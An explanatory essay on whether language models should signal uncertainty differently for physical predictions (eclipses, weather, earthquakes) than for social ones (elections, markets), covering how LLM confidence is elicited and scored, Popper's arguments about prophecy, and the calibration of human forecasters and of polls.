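# Should language models signal uncertainty differently for physical predictions than for social ones?

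## What a stated confidence is and how it is checked

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more of it, and people now ask such programs about the future. Someone might ask whether there will be a total solar eclipse on 2 August 2027, or whether the Labour Party will win the next British general election. Astronomers can compute decades ahead that the eclipse will happen, but nobody can compute the election result. A model may still reply to both questions in the same tone, beginning each answer with "it is likely that". The issue is whether the two answers should sound different, and whether they do in practice.

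The answer to the eclipse question is a physical prediction, meaning one about a natural system whose course does not depend on what people believe about it. Predictions about tomorrow's temperature and the next earthquake are also physical. The answer to the election question is a social prediction, meaning one about what people or institutions will do, as are predictions about wars and prices. Any prediction relies on a regularity, a pattern that the forecaster expects to continue. It may be an exact law (orbits), a long-run frequency (rainy days in May), a habit or institution (parliaments sit on schedule) or a loose tendency (governments lose support over time). Some social predictions rely on firmer regularities than some physical ones. The banks will almost certainly open on Monday, but nobody can predict the date of an earthquake.

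### Numbers, words and refusals

A model's stated confidence is how sure it says it is. It can give a probability, use a hedging word or decline to answer. A hedge is anything that weakens a prediction, such as "may", "probably" or "60%". Blanket hedging means hedging to about the same degree whatever the question, so that the hedge carries no information. For example, a model might say "likely" about both an eclipse and an election result.

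The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it as a number. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked a range of models 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026 and required each reply to contain a field called "probability_yes", a number from 0 to 1. *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) lists three alternatives. Researchers can read the probabilities that the model assigns to each word fragment as it writes, examine its internal states, or ask the question many times and measure how much the answers agree. Users of most commercial models see only the text, so they can only ask for a number or repeat the question.

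Asking a model the same question several times and checking how often its answers agree can mislead when the question is about the future. A model that gives a party a 60% chance of winning may name that party as the winner ten times out of ten, even though the outcome is still uncertain. For forecasts, it is usually better to examine the probability the model states.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe more elaborate prompts that ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each. Some include a "none of the above" option and require the probabilities to add up to 1, which suits a question such as who will win an election with five parties. They also describe three ways to convert a phrase such as "I am not very sure" into a number, which might be 0.3. People can assign a value to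 each phrase, researchers can derive the conversion from a small set of scored answers, or a second model can interpret the phrase in context. Their main reservation about all these methods is that a model's reported confidence may reflect a style of talking it picked up in training.

There is some evidence for that worry. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, and mostly on multiples of five. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it. For one cluster of wrong answers the figure was near zero under the user's name and as high as 60% under the model's. The format of the question matters as well. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) followed up 1,260 responses about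 child-welfare cases by asking for confidence as a percentage and as a category. In 331 cases the model chose "N/A" for the percentage and still picked a category, while the reverse happened four times. (The two questions also differed in wording, so the scale may not be the whole cause.)

Refusals are the hardest signal to interpret. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, and many declined to predict the presidential winner. The team inferred implicit forecasts from the models' answers about exit polls. These forecasts favored Harris on some questions and Trump on others, so the models were not withholding a settled view. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports similar refusals and conjectures that companies built them in deliberately, out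 of caution about election misinformation. If so, we can learn about a company's policy from a refusal, but very little about the odds.

Some models still decline to give forecasts. In two of the four set-ups that Wang and colleagues tried, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol gave no forecast for 22 or 23 of the 287 questions, mostly because they declined political ones. Wang and colleagues scored each run only on the questions it answered. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four-choice questions, instead counts a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the score of a model that refuses whenever a question is hard. On a yes-or-no question, the equivalent confidence would be 50%.

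### The probability of "yes" and confidence in one's own answer

Suppose a model gives Labour a 20% chance of winning. It should write "20%" if the user wants the probability that the answer is yes, or "no, 80%" if the user wants an answer and the model's confidence in it. Both replies express the same belief, but they use different scales. The probability of yes can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, while confidence in one's own yes-or-no answer cannot sensibly fall below 50%, because a forecaster who was less confident than that would switch answers.

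Researchers use both formats, confidence in the model's answer and the probability of the claim or event. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the sample reply to the claim that the Sahara is the world's largest desert is "False" with a confidence of 0.85, which gives the claim a 15% chance of being true. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) defines a forecast as the model's belief that a question will resolve to yes. This second format makes consistency easy to check, because two rival parties cannot both have a 60% chance of winning the same presidency.

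Mixing the two formats can invalidate a result. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The models had to answer yes or no and then give their confidence "that the answer is 'yes'". But the prompt also included the guidance that a model with 70% confidence should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes confidence in one's own answer. GPT-5.2-XHigh, an OpenAI model, answered no 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. Taken literally, these answers mean it repeatedly predicted that events would not happen while giving them at least even odds. It was far more probably reporting confidence in its "no".

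| Model | Times it answered "no" | Times it gave a number below 50 | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 231 | 1 | 0.395 |

The last column gives the average gap between the stated numbers and the outcomes. It is smallest for Claude Opus 4.5, whose two counts nearly agree, and largest for GPT-5.2-XHigh, whose two counts differ most. Nel treated every number as a probability of yes, since the "accuracy" figures for GPT-5.2 add up to the 121 questions that resolved yes, not the 196 that the model answered correctly. If its numbers are read as confidence in its own answers, they average about 80%, while 65% of the answers were correct. The model is still overconfident on that reading, but by about 15 points on average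 instead of 40. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration therefore depends partly on how each model interpreted one line of a prompt.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability occur. Discrimination, which statisticians call resolution, is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. The base rate is how often events of a given kind happen, and someone who knows nothing else would use it as their forecast.

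A forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance and ten others a 20% chance. Eight events in the first group happen, and two in the second. Calibration is exact in the low group and slightly off in the high one. Discrimination is good, since events in the high group happened four times as often. Ten of the twenty events happened, so the base rate is 50%, and someone who said 50% every time would have had perfect calibration but no discrimination. A calibration figure alone therefore cannot show whether a model's hedges are useful.

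The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. In the example, the eight events that were given 90% and happened add 0.01 each, and the two that didn't happen add 0.81 each. In the low group, the two events that happened add 0.64 each, and the eight that didn't add 0.04 each. The total is 3.30, and dividing by 20 gives a score of 0.165.

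The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a score on which a forecaster expects to do best by stating the probability it believes. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives the result, and the algebra takes one line. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term vanishes only when p = q. With a belief of 70%, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average, retreating to 50% costs 0.25, and claiming certainty costs 0.30. The term q(1 − q) stays whatever the forecaster does. A dead-even election costs a perfect forecaster 0.25 on average and an eclipse costs nothing, so raw Brier scores on different subjects partly measure the subjects. (Statisticians can split the score into parts for calibration, discrimination and the difficulty of the questions.)

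The skill score corrects for some of this. It is the share by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on that of a baseline, here the base rate r, whose own Brier score is r(1 − r):

Skill score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ baseline Brier score)

The forecaster above has a skill score of 1 − 0.165/0.25 = 0.34. Zero means no better than the baseline, and below zero means worse. Correcting for the baseline can remove most of the difference between two Brier scores. In Nel's data, Claude Opus 4.5 has a better Brier score on elections (0.172) than on climate and weather (0.229), but its skill scores are nearly the same, at about −0.04 and −0.03. Only 21% of the election questions resolved yes, against a third of the weather questions, and stating those base rates every time would have scored 0.165 and 0.222. With only 24 election questions and nine on weather, neither skill score is strong evidence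 of how well the model forecasts.

Expected calibration error isolates calibration. Researchers group the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and average the gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts:

Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |mean forecast in bin b − frequency in bin b|

In the example, half the forecasts are off by 0.10 and half are off by 0, so the average is 0.05. The forecaster who always said 50% gets a perfect score of 0.

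That figure shows the size of the gap but not its direction, which researchers can find by fitting a recalibration slope. They convert each probability to odds, then find the exponent that makes the odds best fit the outcomes. This exponent is the slope. A slope above 1 means the forecasts were too close to 50%. With a slope of 2, for example, a stated 60% (odds of 1.5) should have been 69% (odds of 2.25). A slope below 1 means the forecasts were too extreme. With a slope of 0.5, a stated 90% should have been 75%.

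The Brier Index puts the Brier score on a friendlier scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

so that 100 is perfect foresight and a constant 50% scores 50. A Brier score of 0.165 becomes 59.4, the same as for someone who says 59.4% for every event that happens and 40.6% for every event that does not. It is not a percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not is right about the direction every time and scores 51. Kučinskas and colleagues first called the index strictly proper and then withdrew the claim after readers objected, though with ten or more independent questions the best strategy is already very close to honesty.

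Epoch AI, a research group that republishes these scores, treats a score of 50 as equivalent to an uninformed guess. This holds if the guesser has no idea how often such questions resolve yes. In a set of 300 market questions that Wang and colleagues built, 22% resolved yes, and forecasting 22% for every question would have scored 58.4.

### Chance in the world and lack of knowledge

A forecaster can be unsure for two reasons, and these scores do not distinguish between them. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, writing in Scientific American, illustrates the two with a coin. Before tossing it, he asks people for the probability of heads, and they readily say 50–50. Then he tosses it, peeks, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate and then repeat 50–50, although the randomness is over and only their ignorance remains. The uncertainty before the toss is aleatoric, from the Latin for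 dice, meaning that it comes from chance in the world and no available information would settle it. After the toss it is epistemic, a lack of knowledge that more information would settle. Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability* recounts that the philosopher Ian Hacking called probability "Janus-faced" because the same number expresses both kinds of uncertainty.

Most forecasts contain both uncertainty that more data would reduce and uncertainty that it would not. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin that may be biased. A thousand practice tosses would give a good estimate of the bias, but the next toss would still be random. An election in a month is similar. More polling gives a better estimate of where voters stand now, but it can't show whether a scandal will break next week.

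The kind of uncertainty an event carries also depends on who is asking. In a guessing game from the University of Dundee, one player tosses coins and sees the result while the other has to guess. Before the toss, the outcome is a matter of chance for both players. Afterwards, one of them knows it, and the other can only put a probability on a settled fact. But *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could beat even odds on the toss, so one analysis may treat as chance what another treats as missing information. An eclipse is the extreme case, since a person without the tables is uncertain only through ignorance and an astronomer is not uncertain at all.

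Language models are often asked about events that, like the covered coin, have already happened but whose outcome they don't know. One of the questions from Wang and colleagues, posed as of 1 July 2026, was whether the first estimate of British growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6%. The quarter had ended the day before, and the statistics office published its estimate on 13 August. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra's training data stop in April 2026. Without a search tool, the model can't know the result of an election held that June or of one due next year, and it might give 60% for either, although the user could look up the June result in a minute.

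## Why some events can be calculated and others only estimated

In his 1948 address "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", the philosopher Karl Popper used eclipses to explain why nobody can forecast history. He made the wider case in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. He was arguing against people he called historicists, above all Marxists, who believed that history follows laws and that social science should use those laws to predict where society is heading. They took astronomy as their model, reasoning that if astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, a mature social science ought to be able to predict revolutions.

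### Popper on eclipses and revolutions

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional ones ("Y will take place"), which he called prophecies. A scientific law on its own gives only the conditional kind. To predict an eclipse unconditionally, an astronomer must also know where the Sun and Moon are now and be confident that nothing will disturb them before the date in question. Popper argued that over long periods, this confidence makes sense only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Empty space isolates the solar system, and its bodies keep repeating the same orbits. Societies trade, fight and learn from one another, and their histories don't repeat in regular cycles.

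Popper also thought that historicists confused laws with trends. A law holds everywhere, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of a long trend towards greater freedom, which a pandemic or a technology useful to dictators could interrupt. Popper accepted that there may be social laws within a particular system, such as supply and demand in a market economy, but he denied that any law governs how one kind of society changes into the next.

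Popper also argues that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, at least where it depends on new knowledge. What people know affects what they do, so the growth of knowledge affects history. But nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover later, because whoever could do that would already have made the discovery.

Most replies accept the conclusion for whole societies but disagree about how much further it applies. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) agrees that sociology and economics can't produce theories that predict large historical change. *Predictions* (2009) still defends forecasts of limited outcomes, provided they rest on known causes and give probabilities for a range of possibilities. Petrusek's *Ignoramus et ignorabimus* (1991) is stricter and holds that only the everyday routines of social life are predictable.

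The argument from knowledge is weaker than it looks. Mises Wire points out that even if it succeeds, it shows only that nobody can know all the important developments to come, which leaves room for knowing some of them. We can also predict that people will learn something without knowing what they will learn. For example, anyone can say today that statisticians will know the result of the next census. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a post by the blogger naimisha_forest, quotes Popper's own qualification that the argument rules out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences the events. The post also defends cliodynamics, Peter Turchin's mathematical study of history, because its researchers make conditional predictions and test them against the historical record.

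Popper's claim that historical events are unique needs qualification, because every eclipse is also unique in its path and timing, and every presidential election shares features with earlier ones. Past cases help predict a new one if the features they share with it determine the outcome.

Popper's conditions don't easily separate physical from social prediction, mainly because they exclude most of nature. They require isolated, stationary, recurrent systems, which he said are very rare. *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (Helmer-Hirschberg and Rescher, 1960) groups engineering and medicine with most of the social sciences, as fields that need expert judgment and simulation to make predictions. Novack's Marxist reply, *Understanding History*, describes Popper as believing in a kind of physical necessity but allowing no determinism in society. Yet in his 1965 lecture "Of Clouds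 and Clocks", Popper arranged physical systems on a scale from disorderly ones, such as clouds, to reliable ones, such as pendulum clocks. The solar system belongs nearer the clock end of that scale than the weather does.

### The eclipse of 12 August 2026

Predicting the solar eclipse of 12 August 2026 involved both calculation and estimation. The Moon's shadow crossed the Arctic, eastern Greenland, western Iceland and Spain. To predict an eclipse, an astronomer takes the positions of the Sun and Moon from an ephemeris, a set of tables or formulas that gives the place of each body at any moment. Those positions and the sizes of the bodies determine the shape of the Moon's shadow and the moment when its axis passes closest to the centre of the Earth, which astronomers call greatest eclipse. The astronomer then works out which part of the Earth's surface lies under the shadow, which requires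 knowing how far the Earth has turned.

Nearly all the error in an eclipse's predicted clock time comes from the Earth's slightly uneven rotation. The formulas for the orbits use a perfectly even time scale. The gap between that scale and time measured by the Earth's rotation, called ΔT ("delta T"), can only be estimated for future dates. According to Espenak's *Accuracy of Eclipse Predictions*, tides gradually slow the rotation, while movements in the Earth's fluid core and changes in sea level probably cause further fluctuations that nobody can yet predict.

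*Five Millennium Canon of Solar Eclipses* (Espenak and Meeus, 2006) catalogues the eclipses from 2000 BCE to 3000 CE. NASA's *Eclipses During 2026*, which takes its figures from that catalogue, puts greatest eclipse at 17:47:06 on a uniform time scale. It assumes that time measured by the Earth's rotation is 75.4 seconds behind that scale, a difference called ΔT, which gives 17:45:51. Readings for 17 July and 8 September 2026 from IERS, the international service that measures the rotation, both imply that ΔT was about 69.2 seconds. Greatest eclipse therefore came at about 17:45:57, six seconds later than the catalogue had predicted twenty years earlier.

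A more detailed table by Espenak, in *Path of the Total Solar Eclipse of 2026 Aug 12*, assumed 71.4 seconds and was two to three seconds early. Six seconds of Earth's rotation moves the path about two kilometres in northern Spain. That is no more than the effect of mountains and valleys along the Moon's edge, which Espenak's table ignores and which can shift the path's limits by one to three kilometres.

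All these predictions gave dates that were too early because the Earth has been turning faster than expected. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *A Faster Spinning Earth May Cause Timekeepers to Subtract a Second*, the geophysicist Duncan Agnew attributes a speed-up over about fifty years to the Earth's liquid core and thinks melting polar ice has partly offset it.

The error grows with time because small changes in the length of the day add up. If each day is a thousandth of a second longer than expected, the Earth is a third of a second behind after a year and more than half a minute behind after a century, and the length of the day itself keeps drifting. EclipseWise, an eclipse website, gives a formula for the standard error of ΔT, in seconds, N years after 2005:

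Standard error = 0.36525 × N × √[(0.058 × N/3) × (1 + N/2500)]

The estimated timing error for 2026 is 5 seconds, close to the actual error. It grows to 612 seconds for the year 2500 and 1,885 seconds, or about half an hour, for 3000. These estimates are themselves uncertain. EclipseWise's *Eclipse Predictions and Earth's Rotation* gives about ten minutes for 3000. In half an hour the Earth turns by almost eight degrees, or about 650 kilometres at the latitude of northern Spain. An astronomer can therefore be certain that an eclipse will happen in a given month of the year 3000 without knowing which cities will go dark.

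Whether people can see the eclipse, however, depends on cloud, and years in advance forecasters can only estimate that from the base rate. Eclipsophile's *Total Solar Eclipse 2026 August 12* reports that the sun shines in Reykjavik for 32% of August's daylight hours. Satellite images taken on August 12 in 21 past years show that people in Zaragoza would have had an easy view in 18 of them. On Spain's north coast, the sky was clear enough in only 10 of those years and too cloudy in 9, and the other 2 were doubtful.

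Even on the day, forecasters could not say for certain whether clouds would block the view in Iceland. The Icelandic Meteorological Office's *Final solar eclipse forecast* (2026), published just under two hours before totality, named the areas with the best chance of gaps in the cloud but warned that nobody could determine exactly where the gaps would be. ABC News' *Millions crowd Spanish cities to see country's first total solar eclipse* (2026) reported that crowds in Spain watched under cloudless skies, while in Reykjavik it rained and people could barely make out the sun before everything went dark. Someone in Reykjavik who had asked two years earlier should have heard that the Moon would definitely cover the sun that evening, but that they had about a one-in-three chance of seeing it.

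### Weather and earthquakes

Weather follows physical laws as strictly as the Moon does, but the speed at which errors grow limits weather forecasts. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from the middle of an earlier run and typed in 0.506 where the computer had used 0.506127. The difference doubled about every four simulated days, and by the second month the two runs no longer resembled each other. Lorenz analysed this kind of behaviour in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), one of the founding papers of chaos theory.

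Errors that keep doubling are much harder to overcome than those from the slow drift in the Earth's rotation. Suppose a temperature reading is off by 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every two days, and a forecast is worthless once it is off by 5 degrees. The error grows fifty-fold in between five and six doublings, or about 11 days. Instruments ten times as accurate would add less than a week. Lorenz argued in 1969 that even this is too optimistic, because errors in small features such as single clouds double much faster and then spread to larger ones. Zhang and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), estimated that cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would extend useful day-to-day forecasts by up to five days, to roughly two weeks. Beyond that, the best forecast for a particular day is the base rate for the season.

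Orbits, too, can be predicted only so far ahead. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would make it impossible to predict where the Earth will be in its orbit after about 100 million years.

With earthquakes, seismologists know the long-run rates fairly well and can't predict the dates. Worldwide, each step up of one magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer. In 2015 the US Geological Survey and its partners put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay area at 72% over the thirty years from 2014. If the rate r is constant, the chance of at least one event in t years is

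P = 1 − e^(−rt)

and 72% over thirty years corresponds to a rate of about 0.042 a year. The same rate gives a chance of about 1 in 8,600 for any single day. So a forecaster can be fairly confident about three decades and have almost nothing useful to tell someone who asks about next Tuesday. To do better, seismologists would need to know the stresses on faults many kilometres down, and why most small ruptures stop while a few keep growing.

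Seismologists tried to predict an earthquake at Parkfield, California, where moderate earthquakes had struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, or about every 22 years. In the 1980s the US Geological Survey expected the next one around 1988 and was 95% confident that it would come before 1993. It came in September 2004. Earthquakes are physical events and the experts had a specific model, but they badly overestimated how regular the earthquakes were.

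### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change a social event, unlike an eclipse or an earthquake, because people may hear the forecast and act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy in a 1948 essay. His main example is a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a false rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. Merton remarked that predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. He had also described the reverse case in 1936, when he suggested that Marx's prediction of growing misery had encouraged workers to form unions, which helped to prevent the misery.

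Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the oracle whose prophecy set the story of Oedipus in motion (Philosophy by the Way, 2019). He wrote in his autobiography that he once thought this effect separated the social sciences from the natural sciences. He changed his mind because in biology too, expectations help bring about what is expected.

A published forecast that alters the outcome can still be right by more than luck if the forecaster takes the public's reaction into account before publishing. Two papers showed this in 1954, one by Herbert Simon on elections and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, mainly on prices.

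Suppose a pollster finds privately that 52% of voters mean to support candidate A. If the pollster publishes a forecast above 50%, some of A's supporters relax and stay at home, and each point above 50 costs A half a point. With P for the published forecast and V for the actual vote, both in per cent:

V = 52 − 0.5 × (P − 50)

A gets 51 if the pollster publishes the private figure of 52, and 51.5 if the pollster publishes 51. If the pollster publishes 51⅓, A gets 51⅓, so the forecast comes true even though voters have read it and responded. If voters instead move toward the leader, so that each published point above 50 gains A half a point, a forecast of 54 comes true.

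Simon's proof applies whenever voters react to a forecast without sudden jumps. It can be shown on a graph with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting vote up the side, both from 0% to 100%. A continuous curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the result. The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert later objected that votes come in whole numbers, so the curve isn't continuous. This seems a minor problem in an electorate of millions, where the mismatch between forecast and result will usually be tiny.

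The practical obstacles are more serious. The pollster must know how voters will react to the forecast, and there is rarely a good way to measure that beforehand. Reactions can also change abruptly. If drivers avoid a bridge whenever a traffic service forecasts a jam there and crowd onto it whenever the service forecasts a clear road, neither forecast can come true. Merton's bank has the opposite problem. If customers panic whenever the published chance of failure is above 50% and stay calm otherwise, forecasts of 0% and 100% would both come true. A perfect record would show only that the forecaster had chosen one of two outcomes that differ greatly for the customers.

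In markets, a forecast can weaken the pattern it relies on. McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016) examined 97 characteristics that researchers had found to predict share returns. After publication, the returns from trading on them were 58% lower than in the original studies. Returns were already 26% lower in data from after the original samples but before publication, so some of the drop reflects patterns that were never real. Much of the rest probably came from investors who read the papers and reduced the profits by trading on the findings.

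A forecast can change the outcome it predicts only if people hear it and can act on it. A private answer to one voter will not change a national election, but the same answer given to millions might. Some social predictions don't affect what happens however widely they circulate, because nobody has both the means and a reason to make them wrong.

### Few cases and rules that change

Social forecasters often have few past cases to learn from. The United States held 60 presidential elections from 1788 to 2024, only 20 of them after the Second World War. If some sign preceded a win for the governing party in 10 of those 20, the estimate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be 30% or 70%. Ten years of daily rain forecasts for a single town give about 3,650 cases. Neighbouring days resemble one another, so these cases carry less information than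 3,650 independent ones would, but still far more than 20. Physical forecasters can also have too few cases, as with the six earthquakes at Parkfield.

People can also change the rules that a social prediction rests on, which they can't do with the Moon's orbit. In 2011 the British Parliament passed a law that fixed its terms at five years. Someone who relied on it in 2012 would have expected elections in May 2015 and May 2020. The first took place on schedule, but Parliament then used an exception in the law to hold an election in June 2017, passed a special act to hold another in December 2019, and repealed the law in 2022.

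### Social events that are nearly certain

Other rules are much harder to change. American law sets federal elections for the Tuesday after the first Monday in November of even-numbered years, and Americans voted on that schedule even during the Civil War in 1864 and the Second World War in 1944. They will almost certainly vote for president on 7 November 2028. Many officials, parties and courts would have to cooperate to move the date, and most of them plan around it.

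The number of ten-year-olds in a country next year is also easy to predict, because nearly all of them are nine-year-olds living there now. In a rich country, only about one in ten thousand will die before then. Migration adds a larger error, usually about one per cent in a country like Britain. A forecast for fifteen years ahead is much less accurate, because those children have not been born yet and most of their parents have not decided whether to have them.

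Incumbents in safe seats usually win, but not always. In most elections, more than nine in ten members of the US House of Representatives who stand again are re-elected. In Britain, Liz Truss won South West Norfolk by 26,195 votes in 2019 but lost it by 630 in 2024, after a short and disastrous spell as prime minister. A forecaster in 2020 would have been right to call the seat safe, but should have given her about a 95% chance of holding it, not 100%.

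Totals are often predictable even when the separate events are not, because chance variations in many individual events mostly cancel out. Nobody can name the people who will die on Britain's roads next year, but the number of deaths was between 1,550 and 1,800 in every year from 2012 to 2024 except 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic and it fell to 1,460.

### Does the subject matter in itself?

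The table sets physical and social predictions side by side according to the strength of the regularity behind them.

| Regularity | Physical prediction | Social prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong, even years ahead | A total solar eclipse will occur on 2 August 2027 | Americans will vote for president on 7 November 2028 |
| Strong for a short time | Tomorrow's temperature, to within a few degrees | The prime minister will still be in office next week |
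| Stronger for totals than for single cases | The number of large earthquakes worldwide next year | The number of road deaths in Britain next year |
| Weak | The date of the next large earthquake on a given fault | The winner of the 2028 presidential election |

The physical and social columns both range from near certainty to near ignorance, so a forecaster can infer little about a prediction's certainty from its subject alone. A tougher test is to compare a physical prediction with a social one that rests on the same kind of regularity and see whether the social one is still less certain.

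A yearly social total can be easier to predict than a physical one. Since 2000, the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more has ranged from 7 to 24, while road deaths in Britain have varied far less in proportion, even including the pandemic year.

The formula for earthquakes can also be applied to changes of British prime minister. The office changed hands 18 times between July 1945 and July 2024, or once every 4.4 years on average. At that rate, the chance of a change is about 1 in 230 in any one week and 68% within five years. As with the Bay Area earthquake, a forecaster can be quite sure that no change will come in a given week and reasonably sure that one will come within five years, but can't name the date. News of a leadership challenge would raise the weekly chance, much as a strong tremor briefly raises the chance of another.

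These comparisons support fairly well the claim that predictability depends on regularity and time horizon, and that the subject only stands in for them. The claim needs one amendment, because people can act on a forecast or change the rule it relies on, and no amount of past data rules that out. This is a reason to ask who could upset a particular prediction before its date, and how easily. Almost nobody could change the number of ten-year-olds next year, but anyone with money to trade could move the price of a share tomorrow. A forecaster who lowered confidence equally in both predictions because they are social would be far too cautious about the number of children.

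## How well calibrated people are on weather and on elections

Researchers have scored people's forecasts of rain and politics for decades, and their findings give a standard for judging language models. These models also learn from what forecasters write and can look up the prices that traders set.

### Weather forecasters and political experts

The US National Weather Service has published a percentage chance of rain since 1965. In 1977, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared such forecasts with the weather that followed. In about 25,000 forecasts from Chicago over four years, it rained about as often as predicted at most probability levels from 0% to 100%. In an earlier experiment in Denver, forecasters gave ranges meant to contain the day's highest or lowest temperature 50% or 75% of the time. The ranges contained it 45% and 73% of the time, respectively.

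These forecasters had unusually good conditions for learning. They answered the same question every day, under a fixed definition of rain (at least a hundredth of an inch), and soon found out whether they had been right. People without that practice usually do much worse. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should have missed the true figure 2% of the time. The ranges missed 34% of the time, and 19% after the students had seen their earlier results.

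People can also be badly calibrated about nature. In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead studied doctors who had examined 1,531 patients with coughs. When the doctors gave their highest estimates of the chance of pneumonia, nearly 90%, fewer than 20% of the patients had it. Missing a case is worse than ordering a needless X-ray, which may explain some of the exaggeration. Television forecasters have a similar reason to overstate the chance of rain, since viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. The election forecaster Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 5% of the time.

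Political experts have a much worse record than the Chicago forecasters. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 forecasts over some twenty years from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a governing party losing seats, keeping about the same number or gaining some, and the experts gave each a probability. Outcomes they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and outcomes they called certain failed to happen about 25% of the time. Overall, they did little or no better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, and simple rules that extended recent trends beat them. Specialists predicted events in their own field no better than well-read outsiders did.

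This doesn't show that politics itself makes people overconfident. The Chicago forecasters predicted the weather a day or so ahead, while many of Tetlock's questions were about events years away, and few of his experts had ever had their forecasts scored. People do better on politics when the questions are shorter-term and somebody scores the answers. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues entered teams of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. They found that brief training in probability and working in teams improved both calibration and discrimination.

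### Polling error

Election forecasters rely heavily on polls, whose stated margins of error are too small. For a poll of n people, the usual margin on a candidate's share p is

Margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a poll of 1,000 people in an even race, the margin of error is about 3 points, so a range of 3 points either side of a candidate's polled share should contain the true share 95% of the time. The margin on the lead is about twice as large, because a vote that moves from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes. The formula accounts only for chance in who ends up in the sample, not for people who refuse to answer, say they will vote and then don't, or change their minds.

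In 2018, Houshmand Shirani-Mehr and colleagues analyzed 4,221 late polls of 608 American state-level races and found that the real error was about twice the stated one. Aditya Kotak and Don Moore later found that the 95% confidence intervals of polls taken in the final week before an election contained the result only about 60% of the time.

Averaging many polls removes most of the random sampling error, but not the errors that the polls share. Twenty polls of 1,000 people each would together have a margin of error of about 1.4 points on the lead. Yet in the 2026 US House elections, late polls had the Democrats ahead by about 9 points nationally when they were on course to win by about 14, according to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026). G. Elliott Morris, who runs the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, thinks pollsters' assumptions about who would vote explain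 most of the miss.

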